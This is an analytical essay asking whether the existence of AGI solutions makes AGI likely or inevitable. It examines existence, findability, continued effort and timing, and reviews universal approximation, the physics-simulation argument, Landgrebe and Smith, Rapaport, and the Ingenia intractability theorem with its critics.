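# Does the Existence of AGI Solutions Make AGI Likely or Inevitable?

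## What the inference says and which steps it leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, recounts how AGI went over the last decade from far-fetched speculation to a target that many of the largest AI organisations hope to reach within ten years. Many predictions about its arrival start from the claim that AGI is possible. Human brains already do the kind of thinking that AGI would do, and brains are physical systems, so some arrangement of matter, and probably some computer program, can do that thinking too. From this, the argument concludes that AGI is likely or inevitable.

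That conclusion has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that AGI is likely by some date. *Why AGI is closer than you think*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, calls the brain an "existence proof" that a blind process like evolution can produce general intelligence. It also describes systems that emulate people on most tasks as "plausible this decade and probable within 15 years". The essay bases that timeline on separate arguments from information theory and forecasts of how fast algorithms and hardware will improve, not on the existence of the brain.

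The strong form holds that AGI is inevitable. Its critics include van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists who wrote *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that the AI field began with the theoretical possibility of explaining thought as computation, took this to imply that building a thinking machine is feasible in practice, and then presented the machine as a short-term inevitability. They find an early version of this reasoning in a 1963 volume by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who held that human thinking is information processing, that science can explain it, and that engineers can program computers to carry out whatever science explains. Feigenbaum and Feldman called this a working hypothesis, which is a much more cautious claim than inevitability.

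### Three things "a solution exists" can mean

A program with the right behaviour may exist on the list of all possible programs even if no one ever writes it down, just as a prime number with a billion digits does. Knowing that something exists in this sense can be almost useless to someone who wants to find it. If a safe opens with a twenty-digit code, the right code exists, but trying every possible code at one a second would take about three trillion years.

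Defenders of AGI often cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can match any fixed continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that these theorems establish that suitable settings for the network exist, but not whether training on a finite amount of data will ever find them.

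A solution can exist in a still weaker sense, as an exact mathematical definition that no computer can run. Genewein and colleagues describe one such solution, AIXI, an agent that achieves the highest possible average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Engineers can only build systems that approximate it from below.

"Exists" can also mean that nature contains an instance. The usual example is the human brain, which shows that physical law allows general intelligence in an object of modest size. A theorem about abstract programs does not show this. The brain does not, however, show how to build such an object. Nor is an instance strictly necessary to show that something is physically possible. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes "theoretical applied science", the engineer Eric Drexler's term for working out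 from known physical laws what a machine could do before anyone can build it.

In the most demanding sense, a solution exists when somebody already knows a method that works. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman claimed in January 2025 that the company knew how to build AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) places this claim alongside other shifting predictions from the industry. If the claim were true, the inference would be nearly complete, since only money, time and permission would still be needed. But evidence for a known method has to come from the method itself, not from a theorem or the existence of brains. A common mistake is to establish that a solution exists in the mathematical or biological sense and then draw a conclusion that requires a known method.

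### The four links

Four things have to hold before "AGI is possible" becomes "AGI will arrive by 2040". A solution has to exist. It has to be findable, which means that a search using realistic amounts of time, data and computation can reach it. People have to keep searching, and nothing must stop them first. And the search has to succeed by 2040, as opposed to 2140. The probability of AGI by a date T is then a product, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

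P(AGI by T) = P(a solution exists) × P(findable | exists) × P(the effort continues | findable) × P(found by T | findable and the effort continues)

An existence proof sets the first factor to 1. The product is then about 73% if the other three factors are each 0.9, and 12.5% if they are each 0.5. These numbers are only illustrations, but someone who fully accepts the existence proof can consistently hold either estimate.

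The proof can still raise someone's estimate of the probability of AGI. If they had given the existence of solutions even odds, raising that factor from 0.5 to 1 doubles their estimate. If they had put it at 0.95, their estimate rises by about a twentieth. Most people who argue about AGI timelines are in the second group, so the proof changes their estimates little. Van Rooij and colleagues, for example, grant that an algorithm with suitably human-like behaviour exists, but they reject inevitability and offer a proof that learning such an algorithm from data is intractable (it needs resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem).

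Landgrebe and Smith write that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, though their reasons mostly concern whether a solution can be found rather than whether one exists. They accept that the mind is physical, and they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once somebody has the right equations and starting conditions. They deny that anyone can obtain these for a system like the brain. Whether to call that "impossible" or "unfindable" is partly a matter of taste, but the two claims need different replies. Pointing to a brain answers someone who thinks matter cannot be intelligent, but not someone who thinks engineers will never get an adequate model of how intelligent matter behaves.

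Forecasters often leave out the factor for continued effort because they assume it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, openly makes this assumption. It largely assumes that current investment and improvement will continue, and it lists what could make this assumption fail: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash, or regulation.

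Almost any event can look unlikely when it is split into enough stages, because multiplying many moderate probabilities gives a small number. This misleads sceptics more often than enthusiasts. The probabilities here are conditional, so each must be estimated assuming the earlier stages succeeded. If AGI is findable, partial successes will probably appear along the way and attract money, making both continued effort and an early date more likely. AGI is also findable if even one route works.

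### Possible, likely and inevitable

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Writers on AGI tend to confuse four words that are useful to distinguish.

"Possible" puts almost no constraint on the hazard rate. A thing can be possible while its yearly chance of being made stays at zero, for instance because nobody tries to make it. "Likely by a date" means that the cumulative chance by that date is more than one half. "Conditionally inevitable" means that the cumulative chance approaches 100% as long as some condition holds, usually that research continues. "Inevitable" without qualification means that the condition is also certain to hold.

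If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the probability of still having no AGI after n years is the product of each year's chance of failure, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). The probability of having AGI by then is 1 minus that product. Three invented cases show how much this probability depends on how the hazard rate changes over time.

| Years of trying | 1% every year | 10%, then half as much each year | 1 in 11, then 1 in 12, 1 in 13 and so on |
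|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% | 91% |
| 500 | 99% | 19% | 98% |
| No limit | 100% | 19% | 100% |

A steady 1% chance each year eventually makes success nearly certain. If the chance starts ten times higher but halves every year, the overall chance of success never exceeds about 19%. The yearly chance in the last column starts slightly lower than in the halving case and also shrinks every year, but slowly enough that the overall chance climbs towards 100%. Eventual success is certain when the plain sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. When that sum settles at a finite figure (10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on comes to 20%), success is not certain, unless it was bound to happen in some single year. Bostrom uses the same rule to argue that a civilisation cannot go on collapsing and recovering for ever. He writes that the cycle eventually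 breaks with probability one unless the chance of a break "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate".

"Given enough time, it has to happen" is an assumption about the hazard rate, which can fall for ordinary reasons. Researchers may use up their good ideas, or funders may lose patience. Not knowing whether AGI is findable also makes the rate fall, because each year of failure is evidence that it isn't. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI is findable, with a hazard of 1% a year, and a 20% chance that it is not, with a hazard of zero. Even with unlimited time, the chance of finding it is only 80%. After a century of failure, the chance that AGI is findable would drop from 80% to about 59%, and the coming year's hazard would fall with it.

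The time available to develop AGI is also limited. If each year has a 1% chance of AGI and a 0.5% chance of something that permanently ends the effort, such as a lasting ban or human extinction, the chance that AGI comes first is two in three.

People who call AGI inevitable can mean different things. One claim is that it will come within a few decades whatever happens, which van Rooij and colleagues argue against. Another is conditional and has no date. For example, Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. A third is technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive in a largely fixed order whatever people choose. Bostrom's conjecture does not require determinism, and he allows that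 a re-run of history might have had no Industrial Revolution.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that calling a search bound to succeed in practice means claiming to have a procedure that provably finds the object, if it exists, in a realistic amount of time. That standard seems fair for inevitability within a few decades, but it looks too strict for eventual inevitability, because a search with a steady hazard rate succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 over time even though nobody can prove in advance when it will finish. The defender still needs a reason to think the rate will stay steady, and the existence of a solution alone does not provide one.

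### Bostrom's question and Fodor's pigs

Bostrom asks people who doubt that technologies such as machine intelligence will ever transform the human condition whether their scepticism is "really about ultimate feasibility or merely about timescales". He grants that some of these technologies will be hard to develop, but asks whether that is a reason to think they will not exist in 50 years, or 200, or 10,000. The question is useful because the two doubts need different evidence. Slow progress this decade supports doubt about timescales but is only weak evidence against feasibility. It can also be easier to predict that something will arrive than when. In Bostrom's example, nobody can say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but it may be quite predictable that she will have reached her destination after five.

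He then gives the reasons why development might level off permanently, which closely match existence, findability and continued effort. Physics might forbid the technology, though he thinks this is implausible. The technology might also be too difficult to build. He argues that a long series of individually feasible steps would only cause delay, so the difficulty must be one that can't be broken down into such steps. An example would be a system so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. Finally, humanity might decide against the technology, but that decision would have to cover every country and every underground movement, and hold for tens of thousands of years.

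The argument is strong against "never", but it supports less about AGI than a quick reading suggests. Bostrom argues that some technology will carry humanity past its present condition, and his list includes biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. Every route would have to fail to prevent that outcome, while the failure of just one kind of route would be enough to prevent AGI.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the opposite warning in a 2005 reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which van Rooij and colleagues quote: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." Fodor is right that a thing's being possible doesn't mean it will arrive. But flying pigs are a weaker analogy for AGI, because no industry spends billions on them, and there are none partly because so few people want one. The example shows what happens to a possible thing when the other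 factors are close to zero, but not that those factors are close to zero for AGI.

Bostrom and Fodor do not really contradict each other. Bostrom's question is a challenge to people who say AGI will never arrive when their evidence only supports "not soon", while Fodor's remark applies to those who say it will arrive soon, or certainly, with evidence only that it is possible.

### Which AGI?

AGI has no clear definition, though all of this assumes one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term once belonged to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions in use. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Other definitions require a system to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, to pursue complex goals without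 being told how, to automate nearly all AI research, or to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Genewein and colleagues require only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

Some critics see a problem beyond the choice among definitions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ widely and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine the scores. Genewein and colleagues partly answer this by treating intelligence as a continuum, on which the exact position of the AGI threshold matters little as long as one can tell roughly where a system stands. That works for a system far below or far above the threshold, but the dispute returns for systems near it. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when a research team announced in 2023 that an early frontier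 model showed "sparks" of AGI, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The same thing happened in September 2026, when NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he named no definition or test.

Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that people call "the arrival of AGI". First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Second, widely used products and workflows incorporate it. Third, it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between these events may be long, as when American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, or short, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer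 scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that can do people's work at least as well as people do, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data, so definitions do not explain all of the disagreement.

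The choice of definition affects the existence proof as well as the date. A living brain shows that one physical system can perform at the level of the median human, which is enough to meet the definition that Genewein and colleagues use. But no brain has matched the best experts in every field at once or set off an industrial revolution alone. For definitions of AGI that require such feats, the brain is only suggestive evidence, and even the first factor in the product needs further argument.

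## Mathematical and physical arguments that a solution exists

There are two arguments, one from the mathematics of neural networks and one from physics, that some program for AGI exists, whether or not anyone ever writes it. Both concern only the probability that a solution exists, which is the first factor in the product.

### What universal approximation guarantees

An artificial neural network is a function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights), adds up the results and a constant, and feeds the total through a fixed curve. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single "hidden" layer of such units between the inputs and the output. Their output has the form

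G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + α₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the list of inputs, N is the number of units, σ is a curve that goes from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, and the other symbols are the adjustable numbers. In the universal approximation theorem, Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any error ε above zero, some N and some choice of the adjustable numbers keep G(x) within ε of f(x) for every input.

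The case of one input shows why. A very large weight makes the S-shaped curve almost a vertical step. Subtracting one step from another a little to its left leaves a narrow block, and enough blocks of the right heights, side by side, can closely approximate any continuous curve. Cybenko's own proof works by contradiction and does not construct a network.

In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989), Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved a broader version of the universal approximation theorem that covers practically every function found in applications, including functions with jumps. They concluded that when a network fails at a task, the cause is inadequate training, too few units, or inputs that do not determine the right output. An attempt to build AGI could fail for any of these reasons without contradicting the theorem.

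Cybenko strongly suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", where each term is a unit in the network. If ten blocks are enough to cover one input, two inputs need a hundred, and a hundred inputs need 10^100. Functions with a lot of internal regularity need far fewer, but the theorem does not show that intelligent behaviour is such a function. Cybenko noted that his result generalises a much older one about Fourier series, which are sums of sine waves. These sums can also approximate any continuous function, but people don't treat that as a sign that AGI is near.

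A good fit on known examples also does not ensure sensible behaviour elsewhere. Hornik and colleagues showed that a network with n hidden units can reproduce any n input-output pairs exactly, which is memorisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that an approximation theorem is not a theorem about generalisation (performance on new inputs). *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the theorem also gives no assurance about gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

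Some results show that good networks can exist where no efficient method, or no method at all, reliably finds them. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proved that finding the best weights is NP-hard even for small networks with two inputs, so a fast method that always worked would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) constructed training problems for which a nearly optimal network provably exists, yet no algorithm, even one that uses random choices, can compute its outputs with probability better than one half. The proof uses data points with one coordinate that is either exactly zero or a tiny positive number. A network of the permitted size fits the data in the second case but not in the first, and an algorithm that reads only finitely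 many digits cannot always distinguish the two cases.

These are worst-case results. Bastounis and colleagues use a function that flips between 0 and 1 ever faster as an input approaches zero, and they choose the training data to defeat the particular algorithm. Ordinary tasks may be nothing like this, and engineers train useful networks every day despite the NP-hardness. Still, the results show that proving a network exists does not guarantee that anyone can compute it.

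### The argument from physics

The second argument does not depend on neural networks. Landgrebe and Smith, who reject it, set it out in three steps:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system evolves according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H describes the system's energy, t is time and ħ is a constant of nature.
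3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes.

It follows that some program, given the same inputs as a brain, gives the same responses. This program would count as AGI under a definition based on performance, because simulating a calculation, unlike simulating a storm, produces a real result. The argument leaves open whether the program would be conscious.

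The third step is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Under the older Church-Turing thesis, which concerns mathematics, a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to physical objects. He also showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, and described a universal quantum computer that can.

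Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch writes that the principle was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. The two descriptions can be reconciled because a proof can show that the principle follows from quantum theory, but only experiments can test whether quantum theory describes everything a brain does. No known experiment suggests that brains violate quantum theory.

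An ordinary computer can also simulate a quantum one, but general methods are too slow to be practical. Describing 300 particles with two states each can take 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and Landgrebe and Smith put the number of particles in a brain at roughly 10^26. Simulating brain cells instead of particles would take far less computation. It is plausible that this would suffice, but that is a claim about biology, which the argument from physics does not establish.

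A solution can be shown to exist mathematically without the principle. A person lives for a finite time and takes in a finite amount of distinguishable information, so a finite table could list every possible history of inputs with the person's response to each, or the probability of each response. A program that looked up its answers in this table would behave as the person does, which makes the first factor in the product very hard to deny. But this argument doesn't help anyone build the program. For inputs of just 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters, the table would need around 10^301 rows.

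### Deutsch: possible, but missing an idea

Deutsch accepts the argument. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that AGI "must be possible" because a computer can emulate, in as much detail as one likes, whatever physical laws require objects to do. But he also writes that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thinks that both the people who called AGI impossible and those who called it imminent were mistaken.

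Deutsch thinks that AGI needs a breakthrough in philosophy that would explain how people come up with explanations and criticise them. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, trace his position to Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing at explanations and then trying to refute them, not by deriving them from observations. On Deutsch's view, trying to build AGI without understanding how people do this is "like expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough". In the TNO interview *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he calls AI and AGI "almost the opposite of one another", because an AI has to do what its programmers want while creative people are fundamentally disobedient.

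He can consistently set the first factor to 1 and think that the usual methods will never find a solution. The weak point is his premise that understanding has to come first. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything, and engineers built steam engines well before physicists had a theory of heat. His verdict on progress is also out of date, because he gave it in 2012, before the current generation of AI systems. The skyscraper comparison could still be right about how far today's methods will go, but it illustrates his view without giving evidence for it.

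### Landgrebe and Smith: models nobody can obtain

Landgrebe and Smith make the most direct case that there is no solution, first in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and again in October 2026. Computers run algorithms, which carry out mathematical models. Human intelligence, they argue, comes from a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what such a system does.

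The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic when the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters's work on economics, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 per round. But if a gambler wins as often as she loses, her wealth changes by a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the mean is about $13,000 because a few gamblers have been extraordinarily lucky, while the typical gambler has about 52 cents.

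Machine learning also relies on averages, since training looks for the function with the lowest average error on a set of examples. That average is a good guide to future error only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate. They raise a similar objection to the universal approximation theorem, which assumes a fixed target function on a bounded range of inputs. In nature, they say, the range keeps shifting and a stable function may not exist.

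The concern about changing conditions is legitimate, but it does not show that AGI is impossible, because a system with no guarantee of good performance may still perform well. A computer can easily handle the gamble. A short calculation shows that a gambler who stakes only a quarter of her wealth each round turns the typical loss into a gain of about 0.6% per round. Landgrebe and Smith fairly caution that this example does not carry over to real complex systems, which lack its regularity, but for the same reason it cannot show that non-ergodic processes are beyond computation. The table described earlier avoids the stable-function problem by taking a person's whole history as its input.

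They also write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic situations without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. At least one finite physical system can therefore do it, so they need to explain why a program could not. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations and measurements needed to simulate a brain, and that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

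### Rapaport's replies

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, responds to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He distinguishes the claim that no currently known method can model complex systems from the claim that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith make the second claim and compare it to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this by showing that one that could would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They support their claim with a survey of existing methods and the opinions of eminent physicists that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come.

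The 2026 restatement does not fill this gap. In it, Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as wholes. They may be right, but a forecast about mathematicians cannot establish that something is mathematically impossible.

Rapaport's other main reply is that AGI does not have to copy a brain. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces a system's inner workings, from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. People vary widely in ability, and an AGI would only need to fall somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith ask for a kind of reliability in self-driving cars that only mathematical proof could provide, but human drivers don't have that either. People also act in a complex world using incomplete models. Rapaport argues that leaving things out may even be necessary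 for thinking, much as the gas laws are more useful to a balloonist than a description of every atom.

The same reply answers Landgrebe and Smith's argument in the book that any approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results drift exponentially away from reality. This drift is a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say next year. But a simulated person who drifted away from the original would still behave like a person, just as a simulated weather system can produce realistic storms that never happen on the forecast dates.

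Rapaport compares their argument that AGI is impossible to the claim that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. The inference fails because ruling out one method does not rule out every other. Rapaport does not propose a method that would work, so his objection shows that they have not proved AGI impossible, but not that anyone can build it.

Two of their points are correct. Nobody is going to obtain AGI by measuring a brain's particles and solving the equations, so the argument from physics does not supply a method. Success on past data also does not guarantee success when conditions change. These points lower the probability that a given approach will find AGI, but they are not good reasons to doubt that a solution exists.

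### When a solution exists but is hard to find

Some problems in computer science have solutions that certainly exist but may still be out of reach. A simple example is finding a 128-bit encryption key. This is like finding the twenty-digit code to the safe, but with more possibilities, 2^128 or about 3.4 × 10^38.

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search method that is certain to solve any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of L bits about 1/2^L of the computing time, and checks everything they print. If some program of L bits would produce a solution in time t, Levin's method finds one in time roughly 2^L × t.

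Given a reliable automatic test for AGI, this would be a complete method for building it. The program the search has to find could be a short training procedure that produces an enormous network. But for a program of 20 bits, the search is about a million times slower than running the program directly, and for one of 10 kilobytes the factor is around 10^24,000. Knowing a method that is certain to work is the most demanding sense in which a solution can exist, yet even that is of little use without a limit on the method's running time.

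In the third case, the existence proof gives no efficient way to find a solution. In a Nash equilibrium, each player in a game has a strategy, and no player can do better by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose their moves at random. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, building on work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, proved that finding one is PPAD-complete even with two players.

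A typical PPAD problem is like being shown the start of a path in an enormous maze of one-way paths that never branch or merge. The path must end somewhere, so a solution exists, but the number of steps needed to reach it may grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description. A fast general method for finding Nash equilibria would be a shortcut through every such maze. Complexity theorists generally take this as strong evidence that no fast method exists, although proving it would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

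Equilibria are much easier to find in some kinds of game. In two-player games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, standard methods find one quickly. A particular case can be easier than the general problem, so the training results described earlier support only limited conclusions about AGI.

### Why research is not blind search

These examples are a poor guide to the odds for AGI. An encryption key is hard to guess because a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was. A key with 127 correct bits fails just as one with none does. If the lock instead displayed how many bits were correct, someone could start with any guess, flip one bit at a time and keep the changes that raised the count. This would take at most 129 guesses instead of 10^38, although the number of possible keys is the same.

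AI research has this kind of feedback, because a system that does part of what its designers want is measurably better than one that does nothing, and is often worth money. Gradient descent uses much finer feedback. At each step, it estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, yet engineers routinely find useful ones. The number of possibilities is therefore a bad way to estimate how long a search will take.

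There is also only one correct key, while a great many programs could presumably count as AGI. The odds that a blind guess succeeds depend on the fraction of candidates that work, not on how many candidates there are. Researchers do better than blind guessing because they reuse what worked before and can test components separately.

Feedback can still lead a search to a dead end. Each new storey of Deutsch's skyscraper brings it closer to the clouds, so someone who measured only height would report steady progress towards flight. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI is findable is about whether improvements on today's tasks lead towards general intelligence or towards something that resembles it only up to a point. How far data can guide a search also depends on a learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Van Rooij and colleagues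 argue from their intractability proof, which they call the Ingenia theorem, that no such guidance can be enough in general.

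## The proof that learning AGI from data is intractable, and the objections to it

Most critics of the inference say that nobody has shown AGI to be findable. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and say they have proved that machine learning cannot find it in any realistic amount of time. Their proof, the Ingenia theorem, concerns findability, the second factor in the product. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even one coherent part of one.

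### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof starts from a thought experiment in which an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning under much better conditions than real engineers have. She can keep drawing examples of human behaviour that contain no errors, noise or bias, whereas real training data come largely from text that companies scrape from the internet without its context. She may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable algorithm exists. She needs only a small chance of producing an algorithm that does slightly better than random guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is hopeless under these conditions, it must be hopeless in the real world too.

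They call the task AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia receives a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D. She has to find a program, no longer than K, for an algorithm A that satisfies the following condition with probability at least δ(n):

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how complicated the situations are.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The bars count the members of a set, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a blindly chosen behaviour is human-like.
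- D is the source of the examples, each of which pairs a situation with a behaviour. The probability on the left is for situations of size n from this source.
- K is the memory available for the finished program.
- ε(n) is the margin over blind guessing, and δ(n) is the chance that the learning succeeds. Both must be "non-negligible", which means that for some fixed d they are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough.

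Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies, and ten suit each situation. Random guessing then succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², an algorithm passes if it gives a suitable reply 1.01% of the time.

A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The Ingenia theorem is that no tractable method solves AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that every candidate algorithm runs fast once found, so the difficulty is entirely in finding the algorithm.

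### How the reduction works

Complexity theorists usually prove that a new problem is hard by showing that a problem already known to be hard can easily be turned into it. Rich, van Rooij and colleagues explain the technique in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020). Suppose a parent could easily turn the family's scheduling problems into maps for a child to colour with three crayons, so that any colouring that gives neighbouring areas different colours translates back into a workable schedule. If scheduling is hard, colouring these maps must be hard too, because an easy way to colour them would also be an easy way to schedule.

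The old problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, and its hardness follows from a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. The solver receives a size limit k and a way of drawing examples, each consisting of a string x of n bits and a single bit y. The solver also knows that one of two cases holds:

- In the perfect case, some fast program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
- In the chance case, no program of that size, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1.

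The task is to determine whether a perfect program exists or whether even the best program barely beats chance. If n is 10,000 and δ is one half, the best program in the chance case beats a coin toss by less than one part in 10^30. But despite this large difference between the cases, nobody can tell which one it is by looking at the examples.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method, M, that solves AI-by-Learning. She could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

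1. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as the human response, and set K equal to k. There are two possible responses and one is right, so blind guessing succeeds half the time.
2. Run M many times and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Keep the program with the best score. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

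Some of M's runs will produce a program that beats guessing in the perfect case, where a good program exists, but not in the chance case, where none does. If n is 10,000 and the margin is 1/n, about a billion test examples are enough to distinguish the two cases, and this number grows only roughly with the square of n. M would therefore give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts the hardness result, so M cannot exist. The argument assumes that fast algorithms, even ones that use random choices, cannot solve every NP problem. Nobody has proved this, but most complexity theorists believe it.

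In the perfect case, Dr. Ingenia can get enough data but lacks the time to find a program that fits it. Suppose some program of at most 1,000 bits fits perfectly. Then about 70,000 random examples are enough to be 99% sure that any program this short that fits them all will also be right on at least 99% of new cases. But there are about 2^1,001 candidates, and no fast method always finds one that fits.

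### What the theorem covers

The main objection comes from Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Guerzhoy accepts that the reduction works if D can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. But he points out that D stands for two different things. In the informal account, it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof, the examples come from Perfect-vs-Chance and need not have anything to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on those examples, and the reduction would then fail at its first step.

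The theorem therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. The conclusion about AGI needs a different claim, that every fast method fails on human behaviour in particular. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because different methods may fail on different distributions, so some fast method could still succeed on human behaviour.

Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no facts about people, so the mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced throughout by "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The same reasoning would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although a neural network did it successfully in 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, while the theorem concerns situations that keep growing in size. Guerzhoy's second example, learning whether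 a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, avoids this reply because the task is easy for pictures of any size.

He also compares the argument to calling a particular case of SAT hard because SAT is hard in general. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". It is NP-complete, so probably no fast method handles every list, but a fast method exists for lists in which each condition mentions only two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires checking which kind it is. Van Rooij and colleagues have not done the equivalent check for human behaviour.

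A learning problem with a single fixed target cannot be intractable in the technical sense. If an algorithm for human behaviour exists, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then so does a very fast "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that algorithm. Engineers can't use this method because nobody knows which one it is, but its existence shows that the difficulty comes from not knowing the target. How much engineers know, or can discover, about their target is an empirical question.

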